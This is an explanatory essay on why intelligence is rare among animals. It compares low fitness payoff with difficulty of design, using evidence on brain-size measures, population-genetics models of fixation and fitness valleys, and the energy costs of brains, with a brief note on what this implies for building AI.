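# Why intelligence is rare: low fitness payoff versus difficulty of design

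## What is rare, and the two explanations

Among living mammals, brains range from less than a tenth of a gram in the Etruscan pygmy shrew to more than nine kilograms in the sperm whale, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Most animals have brains near the small end of that range and rely on a fairly fixed set of behaviours. A few lineages have brains much larger than expected for their body size, and some animals can solve problems they have never met before. Only one species has developed language, science and cities.

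Biologists have offered two main explanations for this scarcity. The first is low fitness payoff, where payoff means a trait's net effect on survival and reproduction. Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy and takes a long time to grow, so a more intelligent animal may well leave fewer descendants than a less intelligent one that put the same resources into breeding. The second is difficulty of design, meaning that few designs for intelligence work and that those few are hard for any search to find, including natural selection. If this is right, many animals would benefit from more intelligence, but no series of small, useful changes leads to it.

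### Three degrees of rarity

"Intelligence is rare" can mean at least three things, and the number of lineages is different for each.

Large relative brain size, meaning a brain that is heavier than expected for an animal's body mass, is the least rare. Mammals and birds as a whole have far larger brains for their body mass than fishes, amphibians and reptiles, but there are many exceptions. According to *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, relatively large brains evolved several times among sharks, rays and bony fishes, while relative brain size decreased in newts and salamanders. Among placental mammals, relatively large brains evolved in several groups with long separate histories. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* reports that every order of mammals has some branches on which relative brain mass evolved unusually fast, most noticeably among primates,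 rodents and carnivores. The number of times large relative brain size evolved depends on where one draws the line, but it is well above one.

Flexible problem-solving like that of great apes is rarer. The best-supported cases outside the primates are corvids (the crow family) and parrots. In *Why birds are smart*, Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2023) judge the abilities of both groups comparable with those of chimpanzees. Elephants, dolphins and octopuses are the other usual candidates. Great apes, corvids and parrots make three lineages, and including the other candidates brings the total to perhaps half a dozen.

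As far as we know, human-level intelligence has evolved only once. Isler and van Schaik note in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that the human brain is about three times as large as a great ape's. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain mass changed at a median rate 23 times the mammalian background rate. Large brains in general and this last step to human-level intelligence may therefore need different explanations.

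### How to measure a brain, and what the measures predict

Absolute brain mass is the simplest yardstick. Its drawback is that bigger bodies come with bigger brains, so whales and elephants head the table. Relative brain size corrects for this. Across mammals, brain mass rises with body mass roughly as a power law:

expected brain mass = k × (body mass)^b

Here k and b are constants fitted to data from many species. Because b is less than one, larger species tend to have smaller brains relative to their bodies. Harry Jerison introduced the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass this formula gives. If the formula gives 50 grams and the animal has 100, its EQ is 2. Many studies instead use a residual, the distance of a species above or below the fitted line.

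Popular accounts often give brain size as a percentage of body weight, which differs from both figures. A news release from Washington University in St. Louis, *Why big brains are rare*, reports that the brain of one African electric fish makes up 3 percent of its body weight, compared with 2 to 2.5 percent in humans. The fish does have a large brain for a fish, but the comparison with humans means little, because b is less than one and small animals therefore tend to have high percentages.

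EQ also has problems, because it depends on the fitted line. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* objects to fitting one line to groups whose brains and bodies may scale by different mechanisms. If the relation between brain and body size also changes with body mass, as the recent work on mammals assumes, a single power law will predict the wrong brain size for some animals.

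A newer measure is the number of neurons, especially in the cerebral cortex or its counterpart in birds. Researchers estimate it by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in a sample of the liquid. Because this is laborious, neuron counts are available for far fewer species than brain weights are.

Of these measures, absolute brain size best predicts how primates perform on tests. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reviews studies that found it correlated with performance much better than EQ did. It also predicts how well primate species do on tests of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulsive response, such as reaching straight for food behind a transparent barrier. The results for carnivores are more mixed. In a comparison of 39 species given a puzzle box, relative brain size predicted success, though species with larger absolute brain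 volumes also tended to do better.

*Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports that among passerines, the order of birds that includes songbirds and crows, species with larger brains, in both absolute and relative terms, did better on problem-solving tests in captivity. Species with more recorded inventions of new foraging techniques in the wild also did better, but records of trying new foods did not predict performance. This supports older research described in *Behavioral flexibility*. Louis Lefebvre and his colleagues collected published reports of birds feeding in novel ways and found that, across 17 orders, the reports were more frequent for birds with large forebrains relative to their body size.

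Brain mass is a poor guide to intelligence when comparing distantly related animals. Corvids and parrots have brains of 1 to 25 grams but can do what chimpanzees do with brains of about 400 grams. Neuron number explains part of this. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. Doubling the count doesn't make up for an at least sixteenfold difference in mass, so the explanation also depends on birds having a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain. This is reasonable, but AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, points out that few people have attempted detailed or quantitative comparisons of intelligence between primates and other animals.

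Van Schaik and Song (2023) point out that brain size also rises with the amount of sensory information a species processes and with the precision of its movements. One of their examples is electric fishes, which sense their surroundings through weak electrical discharges. Van Schaik and Song still see a clear link between relative brain size and cognition, but *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* calls the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial". Brain size is a usable stand-in for intelligence within a group of related species, but a poor one for comparing birds with mammals. This matters here because much of the evidence about the disadvantages of intelligence consists of brain weights.

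### The dispute over other planets

Charles Darwin thought natural selection had produced the human mind, but Alfred Russel Wallace, who co-discovered natural selection, thought God had given it. Parker and Gibson (1990), in *Why big brains are so rare*, suggest that a lasting reluctance to treat intelligence as an adaptation may explain why so few people asked why it is rare. The question received more attention in the debate over whether to search for intelligent life elsewhere in the universe.

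The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson opened that argument on the sceptical side with *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964). He multiplied the probabilities that suitable planets exist, that life arises on them, that it evolves in a predictable way, and that it leads to "humanoids", by which he meant organisms with intelligence comparable to ours, whatever their anatomy. He thought the last probability almost negligible, because our species resulted from a very long chain of accidents that no other planet would repeat. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, built on Simpson's case, arguing that evolution does not converge on human-like intelligence.

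The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan discussed the rarity of intelligence in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). Mayr guessed that as many as 50 billion species had existed since life began, of which one founded a civilisation. He assumed 30 million living species and an average species lifetime of about 100,000 years, and admitted that the figure was speculative. Thirty million species at every moment for 3.8 billion years would give more than a trillion, so he must have supposed that diversity was much lower for most of that time. Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently scores of times. Mayr could think of only two reasons why high intelligence had not. Either natural selection does not favour it, or it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

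These are close to our two explanations, but Mayr drew the boundary between them differently. As evidence that intelligence is difficult to acquire, he cited the very high energy needs of brains and Steven Stanley's suggestion that human ancestors had to leave the trees completely before mothers had their arms free to carry helpless infants through the last stages of brain growth. We class both under fitness payoff because they are drawbacks, or conditions for overcoming a drawback, and neither implies that a working design is hard to find.

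Sagan disputed both the value Mayr put on intelligence and the way he counted cases of it. Other things being equal, Sagan wrote, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and he saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants have done perfectly well without it. Sagan also argued that the search was for any creature able to build a radio telescope, not for a repeat of human history, and that many evolutionary routes, each improbable, might add up to a substantial chance. He accused Mayr of generalising from Earth selectively. The one inhabited planet we know of did produce intelligence, with billions of years to spare, and anyone who refuses to generalise from that single case can't rely on the figure of one in 50 billion either.

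Sagan's last point is a good one, but it weakens his own optimism as much as it weakens Mayr's pessimism. Intelligence has arisen once among billions of species, but also once in a sample of one planet, so how rare it seems depends mostly on whether we count species or planets.

### The case for payoff

In the most ambitious version of the payoff explanation, intelligence is useful nearly everywhere and is rare only because of its drawbacks. Isler and van Schaik write in their review of human brain evolution that if the cognitive benefits of a larger brain are diverse and ubiquitous, most of the variation in brain size among living primates may reflect how well each species can avoid the drawbacks.

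Their best-known evidence concerns reproduction. Isler and Van Schaik (2009), in *Why are there so few smart mammals (but so many smart birds)?*, found that animals with relatively large brains grow and breed more slowly, and that their longer lives do not fully make up for it. Past a certain brain size, a lineage would reproduce too slowly to persist. Where mothers have help feeding their young, as in most birds whose chicks hatch helpless, the reproductive rate no longer falls steeply as brain size increases. Isler and Van Schaik think this explains why large brains evolved independently far more often in birds than in mammals. If they are right, large brains were not too difficult to evolve, and they appeared wherever a species could have them and still reproduce fast enough to persist.

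Parker and Gibson held a less pure version of the payoff view. They blamed high energy demands but also "phylogenetic inertia", the tendency of a lineage to stay close to the body plan and habits of its ancestors. Unlike energy demands, inertia limits which changes are available to selection, so even this early statement of the payoff view allowed for some difficulty of design.

### The case for difficulty

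According to the difficulty explanation, an animal with plenty of food and few predators will probably not evolve a better mind, even if it would benefit from one. Selection can only keep changes that help immediately, or at least do little harm, and the changes that lead towards higher intelligence may not meet that condition. A fitness valley may separate the existing brain from a much better one, meaning that the intermediate forms would do worse than the animal does now.

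In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) describe an extreme version of the idea, which they call "Hard Intelligence". In this scenario, workable algorithms for intelligence are rare, no smooth path of improvement leads to the human level, and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In their contrasting scenario, "Non-hard Intelligence", there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, a smooth path leads from the most primitive nervous systems to the human level, and human-level minds evolve on most planets with life.

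Shulman and Bostrom describe the hard scenario, without endorsing it, because our own existence cannot rule it out. However rare intelligent life is, the beings who wonder about it will always find that it arose on their planet. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, on some assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence, but that the record excludes many specific versions of this claim.

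The payoff view fits neither scenario neatly, because both tie the difficulty of the design to the number of planets on which intelligence appears. Even if good designs were plentiful and a smooth path led to them in principle, intelligence could still be rare because the steps along that path did an animal's fitness more harm than good. The same paper gives reasons to take this possibility seriously. Greater intelligence can mean higher energy use and slower maturation, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from its extra capacity to learn.

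Which explanation is right matters to people who build AI, because they avoid many of the disadvantages intelligence has for an animal but still have to find a design that works. The rarity of intelligence gives them reason to expect difficulty if it is rare because it is hard to design, but little reason if it is rare because its fitness payoff is low.

Each explanation may also be right about a different kind of rarity. In a set of slides, Shulman considers the possibility that the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants was relatively easy to evolve from a flatworm-like ancestor, while going from there to human-level intelligence was a hard step, an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. The reverse is also conceivable. The basic architecture of an ape's brain might have been the improbable part, and the rest might have needed only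 a way to support a larger brain. Stanley's suggestion about mothers' arms would fit this second case, in which a larger brain was already within evolutionary reach but mothers needed a way to carry the infant while it grew.

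## What rarity can and cannot tell us about difficulty

Intelligence would be rare if it added little to fitness, and also if it were hard for evolution to design. Counting intelligent species therefore cannot tell us which is responsible.

### How long a useful variant takes to arrive

Take a population of N breeding adults, each with two sets of genes, one from each parent. If useful variants arise at a rate of μ per set per generation, about 2Nμ new ones appear in every generation. Most of them soon die out, however useful they are, because the first few carriers may leave no offspring through bad luck. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out in 1927 that a variant with a small net advantage s has a chance of only about 2s of spreading to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation. Multiplying the supply of variants by this chance gives

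rate of fixation ≈ 2Nμ × 2s = 4Nμs per generation

and the average wait is one divided by that rate. Suppose N is 100,000, μ is one in a million and s is 0.01, meaning that carriers leave 1 percent more offspring. A useful variant then appears about once in five generations, one in fifty of them spreads, and the average wait is 250 generations.

McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, date the first models that calculate the rate of change as the input of new mutations times their chance of fixation to 1969. Geneticists still rely on these models. Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth (2026), in *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations*, calculate the rate this way for both helpful and harmful mutations.

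In these terms, the difficulty explanation amounts to a claim that μ is tiny, and the payoff explanation to a claim that s is zero or negative. The two do not lengthen the wait in quite the same way. The 2s rule holds only for variants that are clearly useful, and a variant with no effect at all can still spread by chance. A fuller formula, which Sewall Wright published in 1938, covers every case:

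rate of fixation = 4Nμs / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

For a population of 100,000 it gives these waits:

| Rate at which variants arise (μ) | Net advantage (s) | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 250 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | 250 million |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | −0.00001 | about 13 million |
| 1 in a million | −0.0001 | about 6 × 10^21 |

A millionfold cut in μ lengthens the wait from 250 generations to 250 million. The biologist Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, puts the average lifespan of a mammal species at 1 to 10 million years, so almost every species would disappear first. But a net disadvantage of one part in 10,000 has a far larger effect, and it is probably much too small for a field study to detect. The payoff explanation therefore needs only a very slight net loss from intelligence, which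 makes it easier to believe but also harder to test by measuring fitness directly.

The formula is a simplification, both because intelligence depends on many variants and because the formula describes populations that have to wait for new mutations. Haldane, Wright and R. A. Fisher, who founded the mathematical theory, thought that natural selection mostly works on differences a population already has. McCandlish and Stoltzfus consider it unsettled how well models that assume a wait for mutations fit nature. For intelligence, the answer may depend on what has to change. If some members of a species already have genes for slightly larger brains, selection can start at once and μ hardly matters at first. If the change requires a type of neural circuit that no member has, the species must wait for mutation.

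Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculated that when many useful variants spread at the same time, each one lowers the chance that the others will reach fixation. In the extreme case, the rate of adaptation depends mainly on how fast sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, and only weakly on μ or s. Strong selection for something else, such as resistance to parasites, could therefore delay the evolution of a better brain, even if it was useful and easy to design. This delay would probably be much shorter than the one caused by a millionfold cut in μ.

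### What rarity does to the odds

A small calculation gives an idea of how much rarity should change anyone's mind. Suppose you start with even odds that intelligence is hard to design and, independently, even odds that its payoff is low. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 0.25. Suppose also that intelligence is certain to be rare unless the design is easy and the payoff high, and that in this one case it has a 0.1 chance of being rare anyway. The total probability of rarity is

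0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.775

The combinations with a hard design contribute 0.5 of the 0.775 probability that intelligence is rare, so learning that it is rare raises the probability of "hard" from 0.50 to 0.5/0.775, or about 0.65. The probability of "low payoff" rises by the same amount. With even odds at the start, rarity could not raise either probability much further. If an easy and useful design were certain to become common, each would reach only 0.67.

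If you now learn that the payoff is low, intelligence would be rare whether the design was hard or easy. Its rarity then no longer favours either, and the probability of "hard" returns to 0.50. If you had learned instead that the payoff is high, the probability would have risen to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Evidence about payoff can therefore do more than the rarity of intelligence to settle how hard the design is.

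Low payoff completely explains away the rarity only because the example assumes that a low payoff always makes the trait rare. This assumption is too strict, since a trait that rarely helps may still help in some places. Suppose easy designs would spread widely in a fifth of the low-payoff cases. Rarity then raises the probability of "hard" to 0.69, and learning that the payoff is low reduces it to about 0.56 instead of 0.50. Some evidence of difficulty remains because an easy design would have had a chance to become common despite the low payoff.

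The inputs are invented, and the 0.1 in particular depends on how many chances intelligence had to evolve. Dornhaus points out that a careful count of those chances would include extinct species and leave out lineages too closely related to have had separate chances. The more chances there were, the less likely an easy and useful design would be to stay rare.

### Where the two explanations run together

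The calculation treats difficulty and payoff as separate facts, and in at least three situations they are hard to separate.

A fitness valley can keep a population from evolving a good design, even one that has a high payoff and is only a few mutations away. *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) analysed the simplest case, in which an adaptation needs one mutation in each of two genes. An individual with neither mutation has fitness 1, one with a single mutation has the lower fitness 1 − δ, and one with both has 1 + s. The model gives each individual one copy of every gene for simplicity.

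Sex can work against the adaptation when the two genes are on different chromosomes. The few individuals with both mutations nearly always mate with individuals that have neither, and many of their offspring inherit only one and do worse. The pair can't take over until the single mutations have become fairly common, and while they are rare they can become common only by chance, against selection. If the single mutations are clearly harmful, though less harmful than the pair is useful, the expected wait is roughly

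ln(wait in generations) ≈ Nδ²/s

With N at 100,000, δ at 0.01 and s at 0.05, the right-hand side is 200, and the wait is about 10^87 generations. The formula leaves out constant factors, but no plausible constant would make the wait shorter than the lifetime of a species. The wait is even longer in a larger population, because chance has less influence there.

The wait depends heavily on how harmful the intermediates are. If δ is only 0.00001 and each mutation arises at a rate of five in 10 million, Weissman and colleagues' approximations put the wait at something like 100,000 generations. A deep valley is easier to cross without sex, the case studied earlier by Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) in *The Rate at Which Asexual Populations Cross Fitness Valleys*, because nothing breaks up the pair of mutations. But in valleys of moderate depth, a little reshuffling can shorten the wait by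 up to several orders of magnitude compared with no sex at all. This can happen if the two genes lie so close together on a chromosome that sex seldom separates them, so that it can unite the two mutations without often parting them again. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* (2026) reports that variation in the traits of individuals with the same genes can also speed up the crossing. So a valley between an ordinary brain and a better one would have to be deep to explain rarity.

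An engineer can make both changes at once, without needing the intermediate versions to survive. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about people who use simulated evolution to produce intelligent programs. These people would notice when the process got stuck, and could help it along by setting gradually harder tests.

This is why a valley is different from a shortage of working designs. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 possible changes, and two of them must be made together. There are about 500,000 pairs, and a computer could try them all if each trial were quick. If ten changes must be made together, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 combinations, too many for any search without some hint about which are promising. If valleys keep intelligence rare, natural selection has been a poor search method for this problem. If intelligence is rare because few combinations work, other search methods would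 struggle too.

Brains can also use a lot of energy because efficient ones are hard to design. Biologists measure the energy use of existing brains, which may be high because no more efficient design ever evolved. Songbirds and parrots pack their neurons more densely than mammals do, which shows that a more compact arrangement is possible, though not that it uses less energy. If a much more efficient brain is possible but hard to evolve, then intelligence has a low fitness payoff because it is hard to design well.

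In the probability example, this breaks the assumption that payoff and difficulty are independent. If the odds on each stay even, but the design is hard in 70 percent of low-payoff cases and easy in 70 percent of high-payoff cases, then rarity raises the probability of "hard" to 0.73, and learning that the payoff is low reduces it only to 0.70. How much a low payoff weakens the evidence for difficulty therefore depends on why the payoff is low. A slow birth rate that follows from how mammals feed their young is largely a fact about mammals, but high energy use per computation might reflect how hard it is to build an efficient brain.

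The third complication is that a low payoff may apply only to small improvements. Natural selection acts on the next small change, which can add little because of what an animal already does well. Dornhaus gives the example of the reed warbler, a bird that cuckoos trick into raising their young. Reed warblers can pick out a cuckoo egg that closely resembles their own, yet they will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like theirs. This is probably because they are so good at spotting the eggs that they seldom need to recognise the chicks.

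There may also be a fitness valley on the way to general intelligence. If an animal's specialised habits already deal with most of its problems, slightly better reasoning may bring no net fitness benefit, while much better reasoning might let it use foods or places that its relatives can't. Comparisons between living species are little help in detecting such a valley, because they mostly involve modest differences in brain size. Evidence that slightly larger brains seldom bring a net benefit is therefore a good reason to think that low fitness payoff keeps moderately large brains rare, but a weaker reason to think that it explains why only one species reached the human level.

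### What each explanation predicts

Since rarity by itself settles so little, the useful evidence is evidence that one explanation leads us to expect and the other does not.

| Evidence | If low payoff is the main reason | If difficult design is the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lineage becomes better able to meet the costs of a brain | Brains often grow | Brains mostly stay as they were |
| The benefits of a brain fall | Brains shrink | Brains may shrink too |
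| People breed animals for larger brains or better learning | A quick response, with losses in other traits | Little response, or one that soon stops |
| Separate lineages face similar problems | Intelligence evolves many times | Intelligence evolves seldom, or only where an unusual ancestor made it easier |
| Time passes before intelligence appears | The wait ends soon after conditions become suitable | The wait goes on long after conditions have become suitable |

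Whether brains grew after they became easier to fuel is a good test, provided that one can tell which change came first. A lineage with a richer diet may have evolved a larger brain because the diet supplied enough energy for one, or it may have needed the larger brain to find the food.

Brain shrinkage indicates that a brain must provide enough benefit to be maintained, but it does little to show whether brains are hard to evolve, because an organ that was very hard to evolve could be just as easy to lose. Repeated gains are more informative. Dornhaus reports that sticklebacks living near lake bottoms are good at learning landmarks, while sticklebacks in open water, where there are few reliable landmarks, never evolved the skill. She concludes that cognitive skills can appear and disappear quickly as their benefits change. This is strong evidence that low fitness benefits limit particular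 skills, at least where closely related species have gained the same skill several times. It may not apply to the flexible problem-solving of apes and crows, which is very different from landmark learning.

Breeding experiments come closest to separating μ from s. A breeder who lets only the largest-brained animals reproduce selects for larger brains, whatever their effect on fitness in the wild, so the result depends on whether suitable variants are available. If brain size did not increase, that would be strong evidence for difficulty. An increase would be weaker evidence against it, because a quick response probably draws on differences the animals already had. It would show that a somewhat larger brain is easy to evolve, but not whether a new kind of brain is.

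The number of times intelligence has evolved can rule out some extreme claims. Suppose that problem-solving like that of great apes was so hard to evolve that we should expect only 0.1 origins in the whole history of animals. If the origins were independent, the chance of three or more would be about one in 6,500, yet great apes, corvids and parrots already make three. But these origins may not have been independent. In his slides, Shulman allows that the common ancestor of the cleverer animals may have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend. The improbable event would then have happened once, in that ancestor, and we could infer little from the later origins about how hard it was.

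We can count only one origin of human-level intelligence, and that is consistent with a wide range of difficulties. The probability of exactly one origin is about 0.09 if the expected number is 0.1, and about 0.15 if the expected number is three. We also cannot rule out much smaller expected numbers, because nobody would be here to count if there had been no origins.

A trait that evolved only once need not have been difficult to evolve. Dornhaus suggests that the human brain may have grown through sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it attracts mates. Such traits can be extravagant and peculiar to one species, like the peacock's tail, whose rarity nobody takes as a sign that long feathers are hard to evolve. If she is right, human intelligence is rare because of its fitness payoff. The path from an ape's brain to ours must also have been fairly smooth, because mate choice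 could not otherwise have led our ancestors along it. However, she also holds that a scientific explanation of human intelligence must predict how intelligent other species will be. Her own proposal does poorly by that standard because it does not predict which species will come to prefer clever mates.

Waiting times are the hardest of these to interpret, because we need to know when conditions became suitable. Many large mammals, including other primates, have lived on the African savannah, and only our lineage there came anywhere near human intelligence. This is a long wait, and so evidence for difficulty, only if conditions were suitable for the other species too. A baboon and an early human on the same plain may not have benefited equally from a better brain, because two species in the same place may depend on different foods and fear different predators. Dornhaus notes that one can also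 live in a stable environment while the other lives in a changeable one.

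## What a brain costs in energy

An adult human's brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 to 25 percent of the body's energy at rest, according to *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022). *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of resting energy use at 3 to 4 percent in most mammals and about 8 percent in monkeys and apes. Published figures vary, and *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* gives about 8 percent for mice and over 10 percent for primates.

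### Why the supply has to be constant

Neurons signal by letting electrically charged atoms flow through their membranes, and then use energy to pump those atoms back. About 70 percent of the energy the brain gets from glucose, its main fuel, goes on signalling, according to *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain*. The rest goes on upkeep, including maintaining the electrical charge of neurons that aren't signalling. Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* reports that brain tissue uses about 22 times as much energy as the same weight of muscle.

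A hungry animal can rest its muscles, stop growing or put off breeding, but it can't switch off its brain. Even a temporary break in the energy supply causes brain damage, so the body supplies the brain before other organs. The body can turn stored fat into ketones, small molecules that the brain can burn, but Heldstab and colleagues report that these meet only 60 to 70 percent of the brain's energy needs. Carrying fat also makes an animal less agile and increases the energy it spends on moving.

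Brain size may therefore depend more on the worst part of the year than on the average. Heldstab and colleagues cite a study of 1,104 mammal species in which hibernators, which eat little or nothing for months, had smaller brains relative to body size than related species that stay active. Brains also shrank in Bornean orangutans, which go through long periods with little fruit, and in extinct dwarf hippos and cave goats, which couldn't leave their islands when food ran out. A hibernator's body also cools, and a cold brain works less well, so selection may have favoured smaller brains in hibernators because they couldn't feed larger ones or because larger ones would have been less useful.

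### The peak in childhood

Children's brains use a larger share of the body's energy than adults' do. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) combined existing PET scans of the brain's glucose uptake with MRI scans of its size. At birth, the brain used glucose equivalent to 52.5 percent of resting metabolism in boys and 59.8 percent in girls. The share peaked in childhood at 66.3 percent in boys and 65.0 percent in girls. At that peak, the brain accounts for about 43 percent of a child's total daily energy needs.

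Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) puts the peak in the brain's energy demand at about the age of four, which is also when the body grows most slowly. As the brain's demand falls in later childhood, growth speeds up again until puberty. Kuzawa and colleagues conclude that children grow slowly because their brains leave too little energy for faster growth. Slow growth would save energy because the child builds less tissue and has a smaller body to maintain. The timing matches closely, but brain demand and growth both change with age, so they could match without one causing the other.

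These figures have some weaknesses. An older estimate shows the opposite trend, with the brain's share of resting metabolism falling from 87 percent in newborns to 44 percent in five-year-olds. The newer figures deserve more weight because they are based on glucose uptake at each age. Glucose uptake could still overstate energy use if young brains burned much of their glucose without oxygen, which yields far less energy. However, *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* found no support for a rise in such use during childhood. For ethical reasons, researchers rarely give PET scans to healthy children, so most data on glucose use in young brains come from patients.

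### Spending less elsewhere

According to the expensive brain hypothesis, a species can fuel a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less of it for growth, reproduction or other functions. *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs*, a study of toads, distinguishes this from the older expensive-tissue hypothesis, which concerns only the brain and the gut.

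Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis*, observed that humans and other large-brained mammals did not seem to have a higher basal metabolic rate, the energy a body uses at complete rest, than expected for their size. If the brain uses more energy and the total stays the same, some other organ must use less. The liver and gut use about as much energy as the brain, but of the organs that use a lot of energy, only the gut is markedly small in humans. Aiello and Wheeler therefore proposed that a smaller gut freed energy for our ancestors' larger brain. Because a small gut needs food that is easy to digest, supporters of the hypothesis linked the change to meat, tubers and cooking.

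Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, compared brain size with the mass of other organs in 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. They corrected for body fat, because extra fat makes an animal's organs look small for its weight. Across 191 samples from wild and captive animals, they found no correlation between brain size and gut size. Species with larger brains tended to carry less fat, and Potts (2011), in *Big brains explained*, concluded that the typical trade-off in mammals is between brain size and fat.

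Fat tissue uses little energy, so losing it doesn't free up much for the brain directly. Heldstab and colleagues see fat and brains as two ways to avoid starvation. An animal can store fat for a lean season, or it can use its intelligence to find other food when the usual food runs out. Fat makes finding other food harder because it slows the animal down. Humans are an exception, with both large brains and a lot of fat, perhaps because carrying the extra weight takes little energy when walking on two legs.

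The original hypothesis could still hold for humans despite the negative result for guts, because a comparison of 100 species could easily miss a trade-off that only one lineage made. National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains* noted that it was still unclear whether humans were a special case. Some cold-blooded animals show the trade-off. According to Washington University in St. Louis, a study of 30 species of frogs and toads found that those with bigger brains had smaller guts. Heldstab and colleagues cite similar results for guppies and cichlid fishes, but found little or no evidence of the trade-off in birds, bats or primates.

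### Taking in more

When Navarrete and colleagues published their test, it was still common to say, as Live Science did, that humans and chimpanzees have the same metabolic rate. In 2016, Pontzer and colleagues found that humans use much more energy than chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. Heldstab and colleagues put the difference at up to 800 kilocalories a day. This undermines the reasoning behind the expensive-tissue hypothesis, because if total energy use went up, no other organ had to shrink.

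If an adult uses 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest, the brain takes 300 to 375 of them. A great ape's brain is about a third the size of ours, so if its tissue uses about as much energy per gram, the human brain needs roughly 200 to 250 kilocalories a day more. The largest difference in total daily expenditure between humans and other great apes is three to four times that. Humans can therefore fuel their brains from a higher energy intake and have energy left for other things, such as having children more often. However, these figures cover only five kinds of animal, too few to show whether expenditure rose because of the brain.

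Kimberley Sukhum, Bruce Carlson and colleagues studied 30 of the more than 200 species of mormyrids, an African family of electric fishes. They measured how much oxygen each species used and how well it tolerated water with little oxygen. Washington University in St. Louis reports that the species with the largest brains needed the most oxygen and those with the smallest brains needed the least. This need may confine large-brained species to fast-flowing rivers, while their smaller-brained relatives can also live in stagnant swamps. A mormyrid's large brain is partly for sensing electricity, so these results are better evidence of how much energy brain tissue uses than of how much energy intelligence requires.

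Carlson suggests that earlier studies disagreed because they mixed brains of different sizes. A species may be able to supply the energy for a moderately larger brain by using less in another organ or changing its behaviour, while a very large brain requires more food. This explanation fits the frogs, the mormyrids and humans, although Carlson proposed it after seeing the results.

A richer diet is one way to take in more energy. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) compared evolutionary changes in diet with changes in brain size and found that primates with larger brains for their bodies ate more fruit, which is easier to digest than leaves. The correlation was 0.415, so diet accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in brain size in this sample. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, because the reported p-value of 0.022 comes from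 a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would double it to 0.044, just under the customary limit of 0.05.

In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) studied 177 bird and 240 mammal species. They found that basal metabolic rate had no direct effect on brain size in either group once they allowed for body temperature and the size of newborns. Heldstab and colleagues cite an older finding that basal metabolic rate and brain size are positively correlated across mammals, especially primates. Some of that correlation may have arisen because warmer bodies both burn more energy and support larger brains.

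Any animal with a larger brain must get the extra energy from somewhere, so researchers who compare enough organs and habits are likely to find a saving or a richer diet eventually. Finding one shows how the animal fuels its brain, but not that the energy demand kept other species from evolving a larger one. Animals whose energy is scarce provide a better test of whether energy limits brain size, because they could have turned out not to have small brains. Heldstab and colleagues list several groups besides hibernators in which scarce energy and small brains occur together. Migratory birds and bats have smaller brains than non-migratory species, and the farther a bird species migrates, the smaller its brain tends to be.

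The same review also describes animals that seem to need intelligence yet have modest brains. Group-living lemurs, for example, face much the same social problems as monkeys but have clearly smaller brains. Heldstab and colleagues conclude that better cognition leads to larger brains mainly where it also improves an animal's energy balance. Otherwise, cognition has to improve survival or reproduction enough to make up for the energy lost.

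### Why a growing brain needs parents

The cost is hardest to meet before an animal is grown. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, call this the bootstrapping problem, since a young animal would need a working brain to find the food that building one requires. They set out several reasons why its income is low while its expenses are high:

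- A brain needs practice as well as growth. Young animals often master difficult skills, such as getting at hidden food, only long after the brain has reached full size.
- Young animals are often smaller than adults and rank below them. They are easier prey, and adults may push them into poorer places to live.
- In mammals the brain finishes growing before the body does, so a young mammal has a large brain to feed relative to its body. Its brain tissue also uses more energy per gram than an adult's while it forms and prunes connections.
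- Normal brain development in birds and mammals depends on play, which can be strenuous.

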